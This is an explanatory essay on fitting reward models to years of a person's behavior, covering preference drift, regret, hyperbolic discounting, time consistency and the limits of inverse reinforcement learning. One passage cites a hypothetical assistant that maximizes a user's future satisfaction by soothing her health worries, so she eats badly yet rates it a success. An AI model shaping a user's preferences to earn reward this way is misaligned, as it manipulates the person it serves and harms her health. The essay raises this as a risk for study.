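# Learning What a Person Wants from Years of Behavior: Drift, Regret and Impatience

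## What goes wrong when one reward is fitted to years of behavior?

A reward model is a function that assigns an outcome, such as a video, a meal or a chatbot's reply, a number meant to represent how much a person wants it. Engineers fit it to evidence of past preferences, such as choices between two options, ratings and clicks. Recommender systems use these scores to select what to show next. Developers of language models use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce high-scoring replies. The evidence usually comes from many people, but it can come from one person's log, a dated record of their choices, clicks, ratings or messages.

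In *SequenceO1*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the system that ranks videos on Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app in China, where a user's log easily reaches 100,000 interactions in a year. Their model uses histories of up to that length. Increasing the history from 512 interactions to 100,000 improved its predictions of which videos a user would finish by 1.07% on a standard accuracy measure. They say long histories capture stable preferences and recurring patterns that a short window misses.

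A single reward fitted to a year of behavior assigns each outcome one value for the whole year. This is easiest when the person's preferences are stable, but preferences can change within a year, as when someone has a child, changes jobs, or takes up running and drops it again.

### From choices to rewards

The usual way to get from choices to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every option has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

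P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the gap between A's reward and the other option's is 0, the model predicts that the person picks A half the time. A gap of 1 in A's favor predicts 73%, and a gap of 2.2 predicts 90%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each recorded choice adds a penalty of ln(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the chosen option's reward minus the rejected option's, and the fit minimizes the total penalty. With only two options, the total is smallest when the predicted share equals the observed share, so if a person picks A a fraction p of the time, the fitted gap between A and the other option is ln(p / (1 − p)).

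Predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility. The size of a difference also mixes how strongly a person prefers one option with how consistently they choose. Someone who is tired and taps carelessly will show a smaller difference even if their tastes are the same.

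People often act in sequences, taking a step only for what it leads to. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers rewards from this kind of behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behavior that earns a lot of it. The researcher assumes a model of how a person with a given reward would act, typically that better actions are more likely, and then looks for a reward that would explain the recorded actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe Google Maps as the largest published real-world use they know of. It used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

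Many different rewards can explain the same behavior, so the reward a method infers depends heavily on how it assumes the person makes choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A method that assumes people choose roughly what is best for them may predict the next cigarette very well, but it will also infer that this person values smoking.

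### The same person at different times

A time-slice is a person during one period, with the preferences they hold then. The period can be an evening or a year, and whoever analyzes the log picks the length. *Time-slice rationality* (Hedden, 2015) argues that, for judging whether someone is rational, two time-slices of one person are related in much the same way as time-slices of two different people. One can use the term without accepting that argument, as long as one accepts that a person might rank things differently in January and in July.

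They might do so because of drift, a lasting change in what the person prefers. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about making decisions when preferences change, the philosopher Pettigrew (2018) describes watching friends become parents. The new parents like their own friends as much as before, but they now rank time with their child above time with friends, when they used to rank it below. Drift excludes noise, such as a mistaken tap, and passing states, such as hunger.

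Regret here means a person's later judgment that they should have chosen otherwise, not the technical quantity of the same name in machine learning. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. How far a session ran past what the person had intended predicted regret about twice as strongly as its length, and people regretted sessions at night more. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, had 17 Android users label their regretted sessions at the end of each day, and found that regret was highest for use without any particular intention. Both studies are small and short, but they agree that regretted and welcome sessions can look alike in a log of minutes watched, which matters when fitting a reward to such a log.

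Hyperbolic discounting is a pattern of impatience in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and only gently over long ones, so a person's ranking of two rewards can flip as one comes near. In the standard example, used by Evans and colleagues, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they take the $100. In an everyday example from the same researchers, someone sets out for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. They go in because the donut is now close, although their tastes haven't changed since they left home. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a constant discount rate, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, and such flips cannot happen under that assumption.

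Drift and hyperbolic discounting can produce identical log entries, with the person choosing A on one date and B on another, and regret may not be recorded.

### January and July

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two options, A and B. In January they make 300 choices and pick A in 270 of them. In July they make 100 choices and pick A in 20. The January gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, which favors A. The July gap is ln(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39, which favors B. An engineer who doesn't know the dates then fits one reward to all 400 choices.

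| How the gap is computed | Share for A | Reward gap (A minus B) | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| January only | 90% | 2.20 | A |
| July only | 20% | −1.39 | B |
| One fit to the pooled log | 72.5% | 0.97 | A |
| Average of the two gaps, equal weights | 60% | 0.41 | A |
| Average of the two gaps, weighted by number of choices | 78.6% | 1.30 | A |

The pooled fit recommends A to someone who now chooses B four times out of five, and nothing in its output would alert the engineer to the error. The usual 95% confidence interval around the estimated gap of 0.97 runs from about 0.75 to 1.19, which looks fairly narrow but contains neither the January gap nor the July gap. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around the same wrong number.

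The two averages in the table also give A, because the preference was more lopsided in January (nine to one) than in July (four to one). Giving each month one vote produces a tie, and using July alone gives B. All of these methods, including the pooled fit, are aggregation rules, which turn the preferences of several time-slices into one ranking or reward function. The pooled fit averages the two months' shares, weighted by the number of choices in each month, and converts the result into a gap.

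So the weight of each time-slice depends on how many choices the person made in it. If the volumes were reversed, with 100 choices in January and 300 in July, and the tastes stayed the same, the pooled share for A would drop to 37.5%, the gap would become −0.51, and the recommendation would switch to B. With January left at 300 choices, the person would have to make 400 choices in July just to bring the pooled fit to a tie. This weighting is hard to justify, because people also click a lot when they are bored, ill in bed, or using an app that has become good at holding their attention. The extra weight on those weeks is an unintended result of ignoring the dates.

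*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the month in which someone made a comparison. The paper shows that with unlimited data, and with every pair of options equally likely to come up, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others.

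With two options, the Borda count follows the pooled share, but with three it can put first an option that loses to another head to head. Suppose 60% of the comparisons of each pair date from January, when the person ranks A over B over C, and 40% from July, when they rank B over C over A. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70%, and the fitted reward ranks it first. If C is removed from the log, A ranks first again, even though C was never the person's first choice. A pooled fit therefore depends heavily on how many comparisons come from each period, but also on which options were offered.

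Halpern and colleagues object that the standard account of reward learning treats reconciling conflicting judgments as a technical detail, when it requires choosing a rule that involves moral tradeoffs. They are writing about disagreement between people. I think the point also applies to one person at different times, since the mathematics only requires a source of disagreement that is hidden from the model.

 

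Pooling makes sense if January and July differ only by noise, because 400 choices then give a better estimate than 100, and discarding January throws away three quarters of the evidence. Large recommenders also avoid the crudest form of pooling by treating recent behavior separately. The Douyin model, for example, has one branch for the latest 10,000 interactions and another for a compressed summary of the whole history. But a model given the full history in order can still get current preferences wrong. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 language models six months of simulated conversations with users whose preferences changed after a life event, and asked which reply would suit the user now. All 25 picked the reply that fit the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies.

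### What changed, whose judgment counts, and what caused it

How a reward model should handle the January and July log depends on three further questions, as does most of the subject.

The person's tastes may have drifted between January and July, or B may be the tempting option and have been within easy reach only in July. Some of the difference may also be noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over a period of up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20% of the time. Some participants seemed to have moved to a simpler way of deciding, while others just looked inconsistent. A swing from 90% to 20% over hundreds of choices is too large to be noise alone, but drift or temptation could still explain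 it.

When a person's preferences change, it is not always clear which should count. In the A and B example, the July preference seems the obvious choice. The choice is much less obvious in an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues' *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it respects what Alice wants now but overrides the instruction she gave in anticipation of this request. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds the view of the person looking back, who may regret what satisfied them at the time or be glad of what felt like a sacrifice. Keswani and colleagues leave open whether to use the earlier preference, the later one, an average, or none of these.

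The system may have caused the person's preferences to change. If the log comes from a recommender, the recommender helped determine what the person saw between January and July. A change in preferences counts as influence if it would not have happened had the system done nothing, and such influence makes the log less reliable evidence of what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. A reward model fitted to her latest choices would score the assistant's work as a success.

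## Why do people depart from their own plans?

Alice told her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food, and later she asked it for fast food. That can happen even if no system has changed what she likes. Economists usually explain such reversals with a discount function, the weight a person gives to a reward according to how far off it is. To value a plan, a person multiplies each reward in it by its weight and adds up the results. A discount function is time-consistent if the plan that looks best today still looks best when the time comes to carry it out, but most discount functions are not time-consistent.

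### Discount functions

Write d(t) for the weight on a reward t periods away, with d(0) = 1. Economists mostly use these forms:

- Exponential: d(t) = δ^t
- Hyperbolic: d(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)
- Quasi-hyperbolic, or β-δ: d(t) = βδ^t for every t from 1 onward

Here δ is at most 1, and a larger k means steeper discounting. A β below 1 produces present bias, an extra reduction in the value of everything that is not immediate.

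Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, measure impatience by the ratio d(t+1)/d(t), the share of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed by one more period. Under exponential discounting, the ratio is always δ. Under hyperbolic discounting, it starts low and rises toward 1. Under β-δ discounting, it is βδ for the first step and δ for every later step.

The choice between $100 and $110 a day later shows the difference. A person waits if the ratio is above 100/110, or about 0.91. The table gives the discounted values for one example of each function, with t in days.

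| Discount function | $100 today or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 100 or 104.50: waits | 21.46 or 22.43: waits |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 100 or 91.67: takes $100 | 14.29 or 15.28: waits |
| β-δ, β = 0.9, δ = 1 | 100 or 99: takes $100 | 90 or 99: waits |

The hyperbolic discounter changes sides once the $100 is less than five days away. The β-δ discounter changes sides only on the day itself.

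### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind. Suppose that in 1956 someone decides how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958. 1958 then counts d(2)/d(1) times as much as 1957, where d(t) is the weight they give to spending t years away. When 1957 arrives, 1958 counts d(1)/d(0) times as much. If the two ratios differ, the person will generally want to divide the money differently than planned.

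So a person keeps to every plan only if the ratio δ between the weights of neighboring years is the same however far away those years are. Since d(0) = 1, this gives d(1) = δ, d(2) = δ², and so on, which is exponential discounting. Conversely, if a person discounts exponentially, each passing year divides the weight of every future date by δ, so no ranking changes.

The theorem covers only discounting based on how far away a date is. In Strotz's example, a person cares more about a glass of champagne next September 26 because that is their birthday. This extra weight depends on the date and stays the same as the date approaches, so it causes no conflict. The theorem also assumes that what the person enjoys on each date does not change, which rules out drift.

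### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so rewards are weighted by 1 at the current step, 1/2 at the next and 1/3 at the one after.

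At the start, the options look like this:

- Go home: 0
- Buy, then go home: −1 + 0 = −1
- Buy, exercise, enjoy: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1

The best plan is to buy the membership and use it. Once the person has bought it, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is still worth 0. The rewards stayed the same between the two decisions and the person learned nothing new, but the weight on the exercise doubled from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on the benefits rose only from 1/3 to 1/2.

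What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict. A *resolute* agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* agent works out the best plan again at every step and takes that plan's next action, without considering that it may not follow through. It buys the membership and goes home, the outcome it initially ranked last of the three. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. It foresees that it would go home after buying the membership, so it never buys one.

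If the agents discount exponentially, all three do the same thing. With these rewards, an exponential discounter buys the membership and exercises if δ is above about 0.59, and otherwise stays out. It does not buy the membership and then go home at any value of δ.

Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three best describes people. The answer matters for reward models because a person with the same rewards could buy a membership and use it, buy one and not use it, or not buy one, depending on which description applies.

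Strotz had already described the naive agent, whom he called a spendthrift, and two strategies for people who see the conflict coming. One is to settle for the best plan they will follow, as the sophisticated agent does. The other is precommitment, which means removing a future option or attaching a penalty to it. Suppose the gym's contract included a forfeit of 2 for going home. At the gym, exercising would still be worth −1, but going home would be worth −2. The sophisticated agent would then buy the membership, exercise and never pay the forfeit. Strotz did something similar with his own salary, choosing to receive it over twelve months instead of nine even though he would have earned interest by taking it sooner.

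He thought the real puzzle was why people don't precommit more often. He answered that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. The prospect of drift is therefore a reason for people not to bind themselves, even though doing so could protect them from temptation.

### Abandoning a plan without present bias

Drift can also produce an unused gym membership. Suppose a person discounts exponentially with δ = 0.9. At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so they buy. Then they lose some interest in being fit, so the benefits are worth 15 to them instead of 30. Exercising is now worth −16 + 13.5 = −2.5, so they go home. The log contains a purchase and no visits, just as it does for the naive hyperbolic discounter.

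*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that people often confuse. Suppose a researcher asks someone how much money next week would be as good to them as $100 now, and the answer is N. On the same day, the researcher asks how much money in week 5 would be as good as $100 in week 4, and the answer is P, for planned. When week 4 arrives, the researcher asks the first question again, and the answer is L, for later.

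- *Stationarity* means that N = P. On a given day, only the gap between two payments matters, and it makes no difference how far off they both are.
- *Time invariance* means that N = L. The person answers the same question the same way whatever the date.
- *Time consistency* means that P = L. The person still ranks the payments in weeks 4 and 5 as they did in advance.

If any two of these equations hold, so does the third. So researchers who assume time invariance can treat a failure of stationarity as proof that the person will abandon plans. If tastes may drift, that inference is no longer valid, because someone can be stationary every day and still change their mind between days.

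A person can also violate stationarity and still keep to their plan. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes a person who believes that a promised reward faces a constant but unknown risk of falling through. Averaging over the possible risks gives a hyperbolic discount function, so this person may give the same answers as the hyperbolic discounter in the first table. But if the offer is still open on day 30, they have learned that the risk is probably low, so they wait for the $110 as planned. We cannot tell from today's answers alone whether someone is this person or one who will give in. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal, whereas time consistency has some.

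Halevy asked economics students at the University of British Columbia these questions as choices between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 paid a week later. Some students received the payments they chose. The 117 students in the main analysis divided as follows.

| Which properties held | Students | Kept to the earlier ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | Yes |
| Time consistency only | 15 | Yes |
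| Stationarity only | 25 | No |
| Time invariance only | 12 | No |
| None | 24 | No |

Of the 61 students who departed from their earlier ranking, 25 had been stationary on the first day, so a test on that day alone would have missed them. Only 12 fit the pattern that most theories of present bias assume, in which time invariance holds and stationarity fails. Of those 12, 3 were more impatient about immediate payments than distant ones. A second experiment with 59 students gave similar proportions.

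These figures do not show that tastes drift within four weeks. Halevy didn't ask anyone the same question twice on the same day, so careless answers may account for some of the changes. If answers that differ by a dollar count as equal, the number of time-consistent students rises from 56 to 70. Lack of cash probably explains some of the rest. Of the 37 students who became more impatient when week 4 arrived, 18 had taken every immediate $100 payment in at least one round of questions, as someone short of money might. Being short of money before payday is temporary, so it doesn't count as drift. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that an abandoned plan is a poor test for present bias.

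### How strong is present bias?

In the β-δ model, a β of 1 means no present bias. Many researchers estimate β with a convex time budget, an experiment in which people divide money or work between a sooner and a later date at various interest rates. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles and found an average β of about 0.95. The average was 0.98 for money, statistically indistinguishable from 1. For effort, where people decide when to do tedious tasks, it was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the method.

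Imai and colleagues also found signs that researchers were somewhat more likely to report results showing present bias. After correcting for this, they favor a β close to 1 for money and between 0.90 and 0.93 for effort. The effort figure is shaky because it comes from 24 estimates in nine studies, and one of their corrections raised it to 0.99.

A larger review, *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), found more present bias. It covered 86 studies and was not limited to one experimental method. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimated β for money at 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). For other rewards, it estimated β at 0.75 (interval 0.64 to 0.86) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume.

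Researchers disagree about whether money experiments measure present bias. The theory concerns when people enjoy something, and people rarely enjoy money the moment they receive it. Someone who takes $100 today may spend it next month. To infer a discount function from such choices, a researcher must assume that people consume a payment when it arrives. If that assumption is wrong, a β near 1 for money is weak evidence of how the same people handle food or chores.

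The timing of payments is another difficulty. People may choose money today because they doubt that a later payment will arrive or don't want to make a second trip to collect it. To prevent this, many experimenters delay even the "immediate" payment a little. *How Soon is Now?*, which reports an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, raises the possibility that these small delays hide the present bias that experimenters are trying to measure. Imai and colleagues found some support for this, since estimates of β for money were lower (meaning more present bias) in studies that paid people by the end of the session than in those that paid later the same day. They also cite an experiment by Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced present bias.

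Halevy defends the money experiments and questions the best-known comparison with effort. In that study, participants made their early decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed along with the date. Some money experiments also find clear present bias. In *Present Bias for Monetary and Dietary Rewards* (2022), Cheung, Tymula and Wang gave 697 low-income Chinese high school students choices about both money and food. When the students decided on the day itself, they took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on the sooner date than when they decided in advance, according to the working paper. The effect was larger for money than for food, whereas studies usually find weaker present bias for money.

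These numbers are easier to judge by the choices they would change. Suppose δ is close to 1, and a chore takes 10 units of effort now and brings a benefit later. From a distance, a person wants to do the chore if the benefit exceeds 10. When the time comes, someone with a β of 0.75 does it only if the benefit exceeds 13.3, and someone with a β of 0.94 only if it exceeds 10.6. So they abandon only plans that were fairly close calls. In the gym example, the benefit is almost twice the effort, and a β-δ discounter would need a β below 0.53 to go home. That is much steeper discounting than the average in either review, although some people have a lower β than the average. Close calls are common in everyday life, though, and a person who faces one every evening can often depart from their plans even with mild present bias.

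### Is inconsistency irrational?

The standard argument against time inconsistency is that others can exploit it. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) lists vulnerability to Dutch books among the problems that changing tastes create. A Dutch book is a series of trades that a person accepts one at a time, but that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 owns a claim to $100 on day 30. Today they would rather have $110 on day 31, so they pay a trader 50 cents to swap. On day 30 they would rather have $100 at once than $110 tomorrow, so they pay the trader $5 to swap back. They end up with the same $100 but have paid $5.50, though nobody took any risk or learned anything new. The naive gym agent loses money in much the same way, without a trader, by paying for a membership it won't use.

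But these trades work only on a naive agent. A sophisticated agent foresees the second swap and refuses the first, and a resolute agent refuses the second. The argument therefore counts against failing to anticipate a change of mind more than against the change itself. A critic can reply that foresight has drawbacks too, since the sophisticated gym agent gives up a plan that it values at +1 and would have carried out if it could trust itself.

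The exploitability argument may also count too many preference changes as irrational. A trader who knew that someone was about to become a parent could sell them concert tickets now and buy them back cheaply later, but few people would call it irrational for tastes to change on becoming a parent. The best reply is that the trader needs inside knowledge to exploit the parent, whereas a trader can predict a hyperbolic discounter's reversals from the discount function alone, and so can the discounter.

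Strotz found nothing "patently irrational" in a person whose preferences conflict with their later ones, as long as they take the conflict into account. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who inherit an estate. The oldest brother decides how to divide each year's income, and cares about some brothers more than others. Each year the oldest dies and the next takes over, with his own favorites. The family's plans keep changing, even though each brother acts sensibly on his own preferences. If a person over time is also many people, or "an infinity of individuals" in Strotz's words, then abandoning a plan is no more irrational than two people disagreeing.

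Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, go further and argue that a consistently forward-looking person has to be time inconsistent. In their view, such a person cares about their overall well-being in every future period, and well-being at any time includes how the person then feels about what lies ahead. For example, suppose that each day a person gives a weight of 0.5 to tomorrow's overall well-being and 0.2 to that of the day after. Today, the pleasures of day 1 (tomorrow) count 0.5. The pleasures of day 2 count 0.2 directly, plus 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 because they also affect the person's well-being on day 1, which makes 0.45. So today the pleasures of day 2 count 90% as much as those of day 1, but when day 1 arrives they count only 50% as much.

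The person in this example would be consistent if they cared directly only about tomorrow's well-being, because the weights would then be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Whether inconsistency is a defect therefore depends partly on whether it is reasonable to care directly about one's well-being on later days too, and it seems reasonable.

Economists often want to respect whatever the consumer chooses. Strotz concluded from his comparison with the brothers that this principle doesn't settle whose choice to respect if the consumer is many individuals in succession. In practice, he would still have trusted a person to divide their resources among future dates, as long as none of those dates was near. Someone deciding today how much to save starting a couple of years from now is far enough from all the relevant dates that the pull of the present hardly matters. But this favors the person who plans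 over the person who has to carry out the plan, and the comparison with the brothers doesn't justify that preference.

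## Can behavior show whether a person changed or was impatient?

Suppose a person picks fruit as their snack for next Monday, then takes chocolate when Monday comes. A reward model should probably reflect a lasting change of taste, but perhaps not a moment of temptation, so the reason for the switch matters.

Say that chocolate gives 6 units of pleasure, while fruit gives 4, plus a later health benefit worth 3. A week ahead, fruit wins by 7 to 6, and present bias makes no difference because it shrinks both totals equally. Any of the following could then lead the person to take the chocolate on the day:

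- *Present bias.* With a β of 0.6, the health benefit counts for only 1.8, so fruit is worth 5.8.
- *Drift.* The person has come to care less about health. The benefit is now worth 1 to them, so fruit is worth 5.
- *New information.* They learn that the fruit comes in syrup, which cuts its benefit to 1. Fruit is again worth 5.
- *A taste shock*, meaning a passing change in how much something appeals. Chocolate is worth 8 on the half of days when the person craves it and 4 on the rest. It averages 6, so fruit was the better choice in advance, but Monday turned out to be a day of craving.

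### Why a reversal proves little

A single reversal could mean anything, but *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, argues that a consistent direction across a large group suggests temptation, because changing tastes should push choices in random directions. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found such a pattern in a 1998 experiment. About 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only 20% did so on the day, and switches toward the unhealthy snack were far more common than the reverse.

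Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that time-consistent people could produce the same figures. Suppose that on the day, 80% of people prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit, and the other 20% feel overfull and prefer the healthy one by 5. Someone who doesn't know in advance how they will feel should pick the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know and 62% do, about 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. About 30% switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

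The example works because a choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose a person prefers fruit by a margin *a* on a fraction *p* of days, and chocolate by a margin *b* on the rest. If they are time-consistent, they pick fruit in advance whenever *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*. This holds for any *p* above zero if *a* is large enough. So the person can plan to eat fruit, take chocolate on nearly every day, and still be time-consistent.

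Strack and Taubinsky prove a more general result for options that lie along a scale, such as how much of a job to do today, where a person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. If researchers know the person's full ranking in advance, they can rule out time consistency only if the person always reverses their ranking of some pair of options on the day. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind that found such a pair.

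Estimates of the strength of present bias have the same problem. In another of their examples, a person plans to split a job equally between two days, but on the first day chooses to do 45% of it on average. The usual method gives a β of 0.82 if the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, or 0.67 if it rises with the cube. It assumes that the costs of working on the two days vary independently and that the person learns both on the first day. Other assumptions about what the person learns, and when, fit the same data perfectly and give values of β from 0.15 to 8.17. Many of the effort experiments in the previous section used the usual method, so their estimates are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest.

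Taste shocks also seem large in practice. In a food experiment that measured people's reversals twice, stable differences between people explained only 4 to 11% of the variation. Still, reversals in most studies go toward immediate gratification, and Strack and Taubinsky doubt that this is a coincidence. The pattern is reasonable evidence that present bias exists, but it does little to explain why a particular person took the chocolate.

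### Inferring tastes and temptation together

One way to handle the ambiguity is to consider many explanations and work out how probable each is. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that does this for someone walking to lunch. It describes the walker by how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how random their choices are, how they discount future rewards, and whether they foresee their own temptations. The program starts with a wide range of possible values, computes how likely the recorded walk would be under each combination, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

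If the walker heads for the vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way, the program infers that they probably either choose very randomly or are naive and gave in to a temptation they did not foresee. If they gave in, they must value the cafe more than the donuts, because they set out for it, but not much more, because they did not keep going. Taking a longer route that avoids the donut shop suggests that the walker foresees the temptation.

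In a record of three walks, the walker ends up eating donuts twice and takes the longer route to the cafe once. The program gives a 59% probability that they prefer the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts and can explain the trip to the cafe only as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one group, 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had chosen the cafe before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people, who lacked this background, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program's three most probable explanations matched theirs. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe.

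That last figure is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and a share of judges is not a probability. The walker was also fictional, so the experiments show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, not that either are right about anyone's preferences. The program also assumes that tastes stay the same across the three walks. This excludes the possibility that someone stopped liking donuts for a while and then liked them again, which would leave the same record.

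### What behavior leaves open about the reward

Even a researcher who knew a person's discount function and had unlimited data on their behavior could not fully determine their reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under exponential discounting, behavior determines the reward only up to a potential, which is a number attached to each state the person can be in. Suppose we add a bonus for reaching a state and subtract a matching amount, adjusted for the delay, from the reward for every action available there. This change, called potential shaping, leaves all the person's choices the same.

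Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity persists under other kinds of discounting. They also show that in nearly all environments, two rewards can fit the same behavior but lead to different choices under a different discount function. This is a problem for correcting for impatience by inferring a reward from impatient behavior and then working out what a more patient person with that reward would do.

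The naive gym member from the previous section, who buys a membership and then goes home, illustrates this. The middle column below has the original rewards, and the right column has a shaped version.

| | Original | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 14 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Reward for going home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Reward for enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
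| Value at the start of buying and exercising | 1 | 1 |
| Value at the start of buying and going home | −1 | −1 |
| Value at the gym of exercising rather than going home | −1 | −1 |
| Total for buying and exercising, without discounting | 13 | −2 |

Going home at the start is worth 0 in both versions. A naive hyperbolic discounter therefore behaves identically under both rewards, so no amount of data on this decision can show which reward the person has. But a person who doesn't discount at all would join the gym and exercise under the original reward, and go home under the shaped one.

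Formally, let Q(s, a) be how valuable an action a looks to a naive person in state s. It equals the action's reward plus the discounted value of the best plan from then on. Suppose the person takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(αQ(s, a)), where α measures how consistently they choose. Two rewards then produce the same behavior exactly when there is a function Φ such that, in every state and for every action,

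Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it cancels out of the probabilities. In the table, Φ is 30 at the gym and 0 elsewhere. The same result holds for a sophisticated person if Q accounts for what they will actually do later.

The theorem about different discount functions compares d₁, which the person uses, with d₂. If d₁(1) and d₂(1) differ, then for every reward there is another reward that produces the same behavior under d₁ but different behavior under d₂. This holds in any environment where episodes end within a fixed number of steps and the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end. If d₁(1) and d₂(1) are equal and the functions differ only at later steps, Skalse and Abate prove that the result holds in some environments, but not that it holds in nearly all of them.

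Economists often need to know whether a person changed or was impatient because, as Rawat and Rust explain, they infer preferences partly to judge how people would fare under untried policies. A system that only predicts or imitates behavior doesn't need to make this distinction.

The theorem shows that misleading rewards fit the data, but it doesn't show that a particular method will choose one. Extra assumptions can rule out these rewards. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that the researcher already knows the reward for one action in each state, and shows that this makes the reward unique under exponential discounting. In the gym example, assuming that going home is always worth 0 rules out the shaped reward. But going home may not always be worth 0, since some people feel bad about leaving a gym they have just paid for.

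A modeler's mistakes about what the person knows can also distort the learned reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that the reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the modeler left out. For example, someone who skips the gym because they think it closes at six may look like someone who hates exercise.

### Can any reward explain any behavior?

Skalse and Abate assume that the researcher knows how a person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A "planner" is their term for whatever connects a person's reward to their behavior, including biases and lapses. For any reward and any behavior, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behavior.

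The person who took the chocolate may have wanted it and chosen well, wanted to avoid it and chosen as badly as possible, or wanted nothing and acted mechanically. All three accounts fit the whole record of their behavior.

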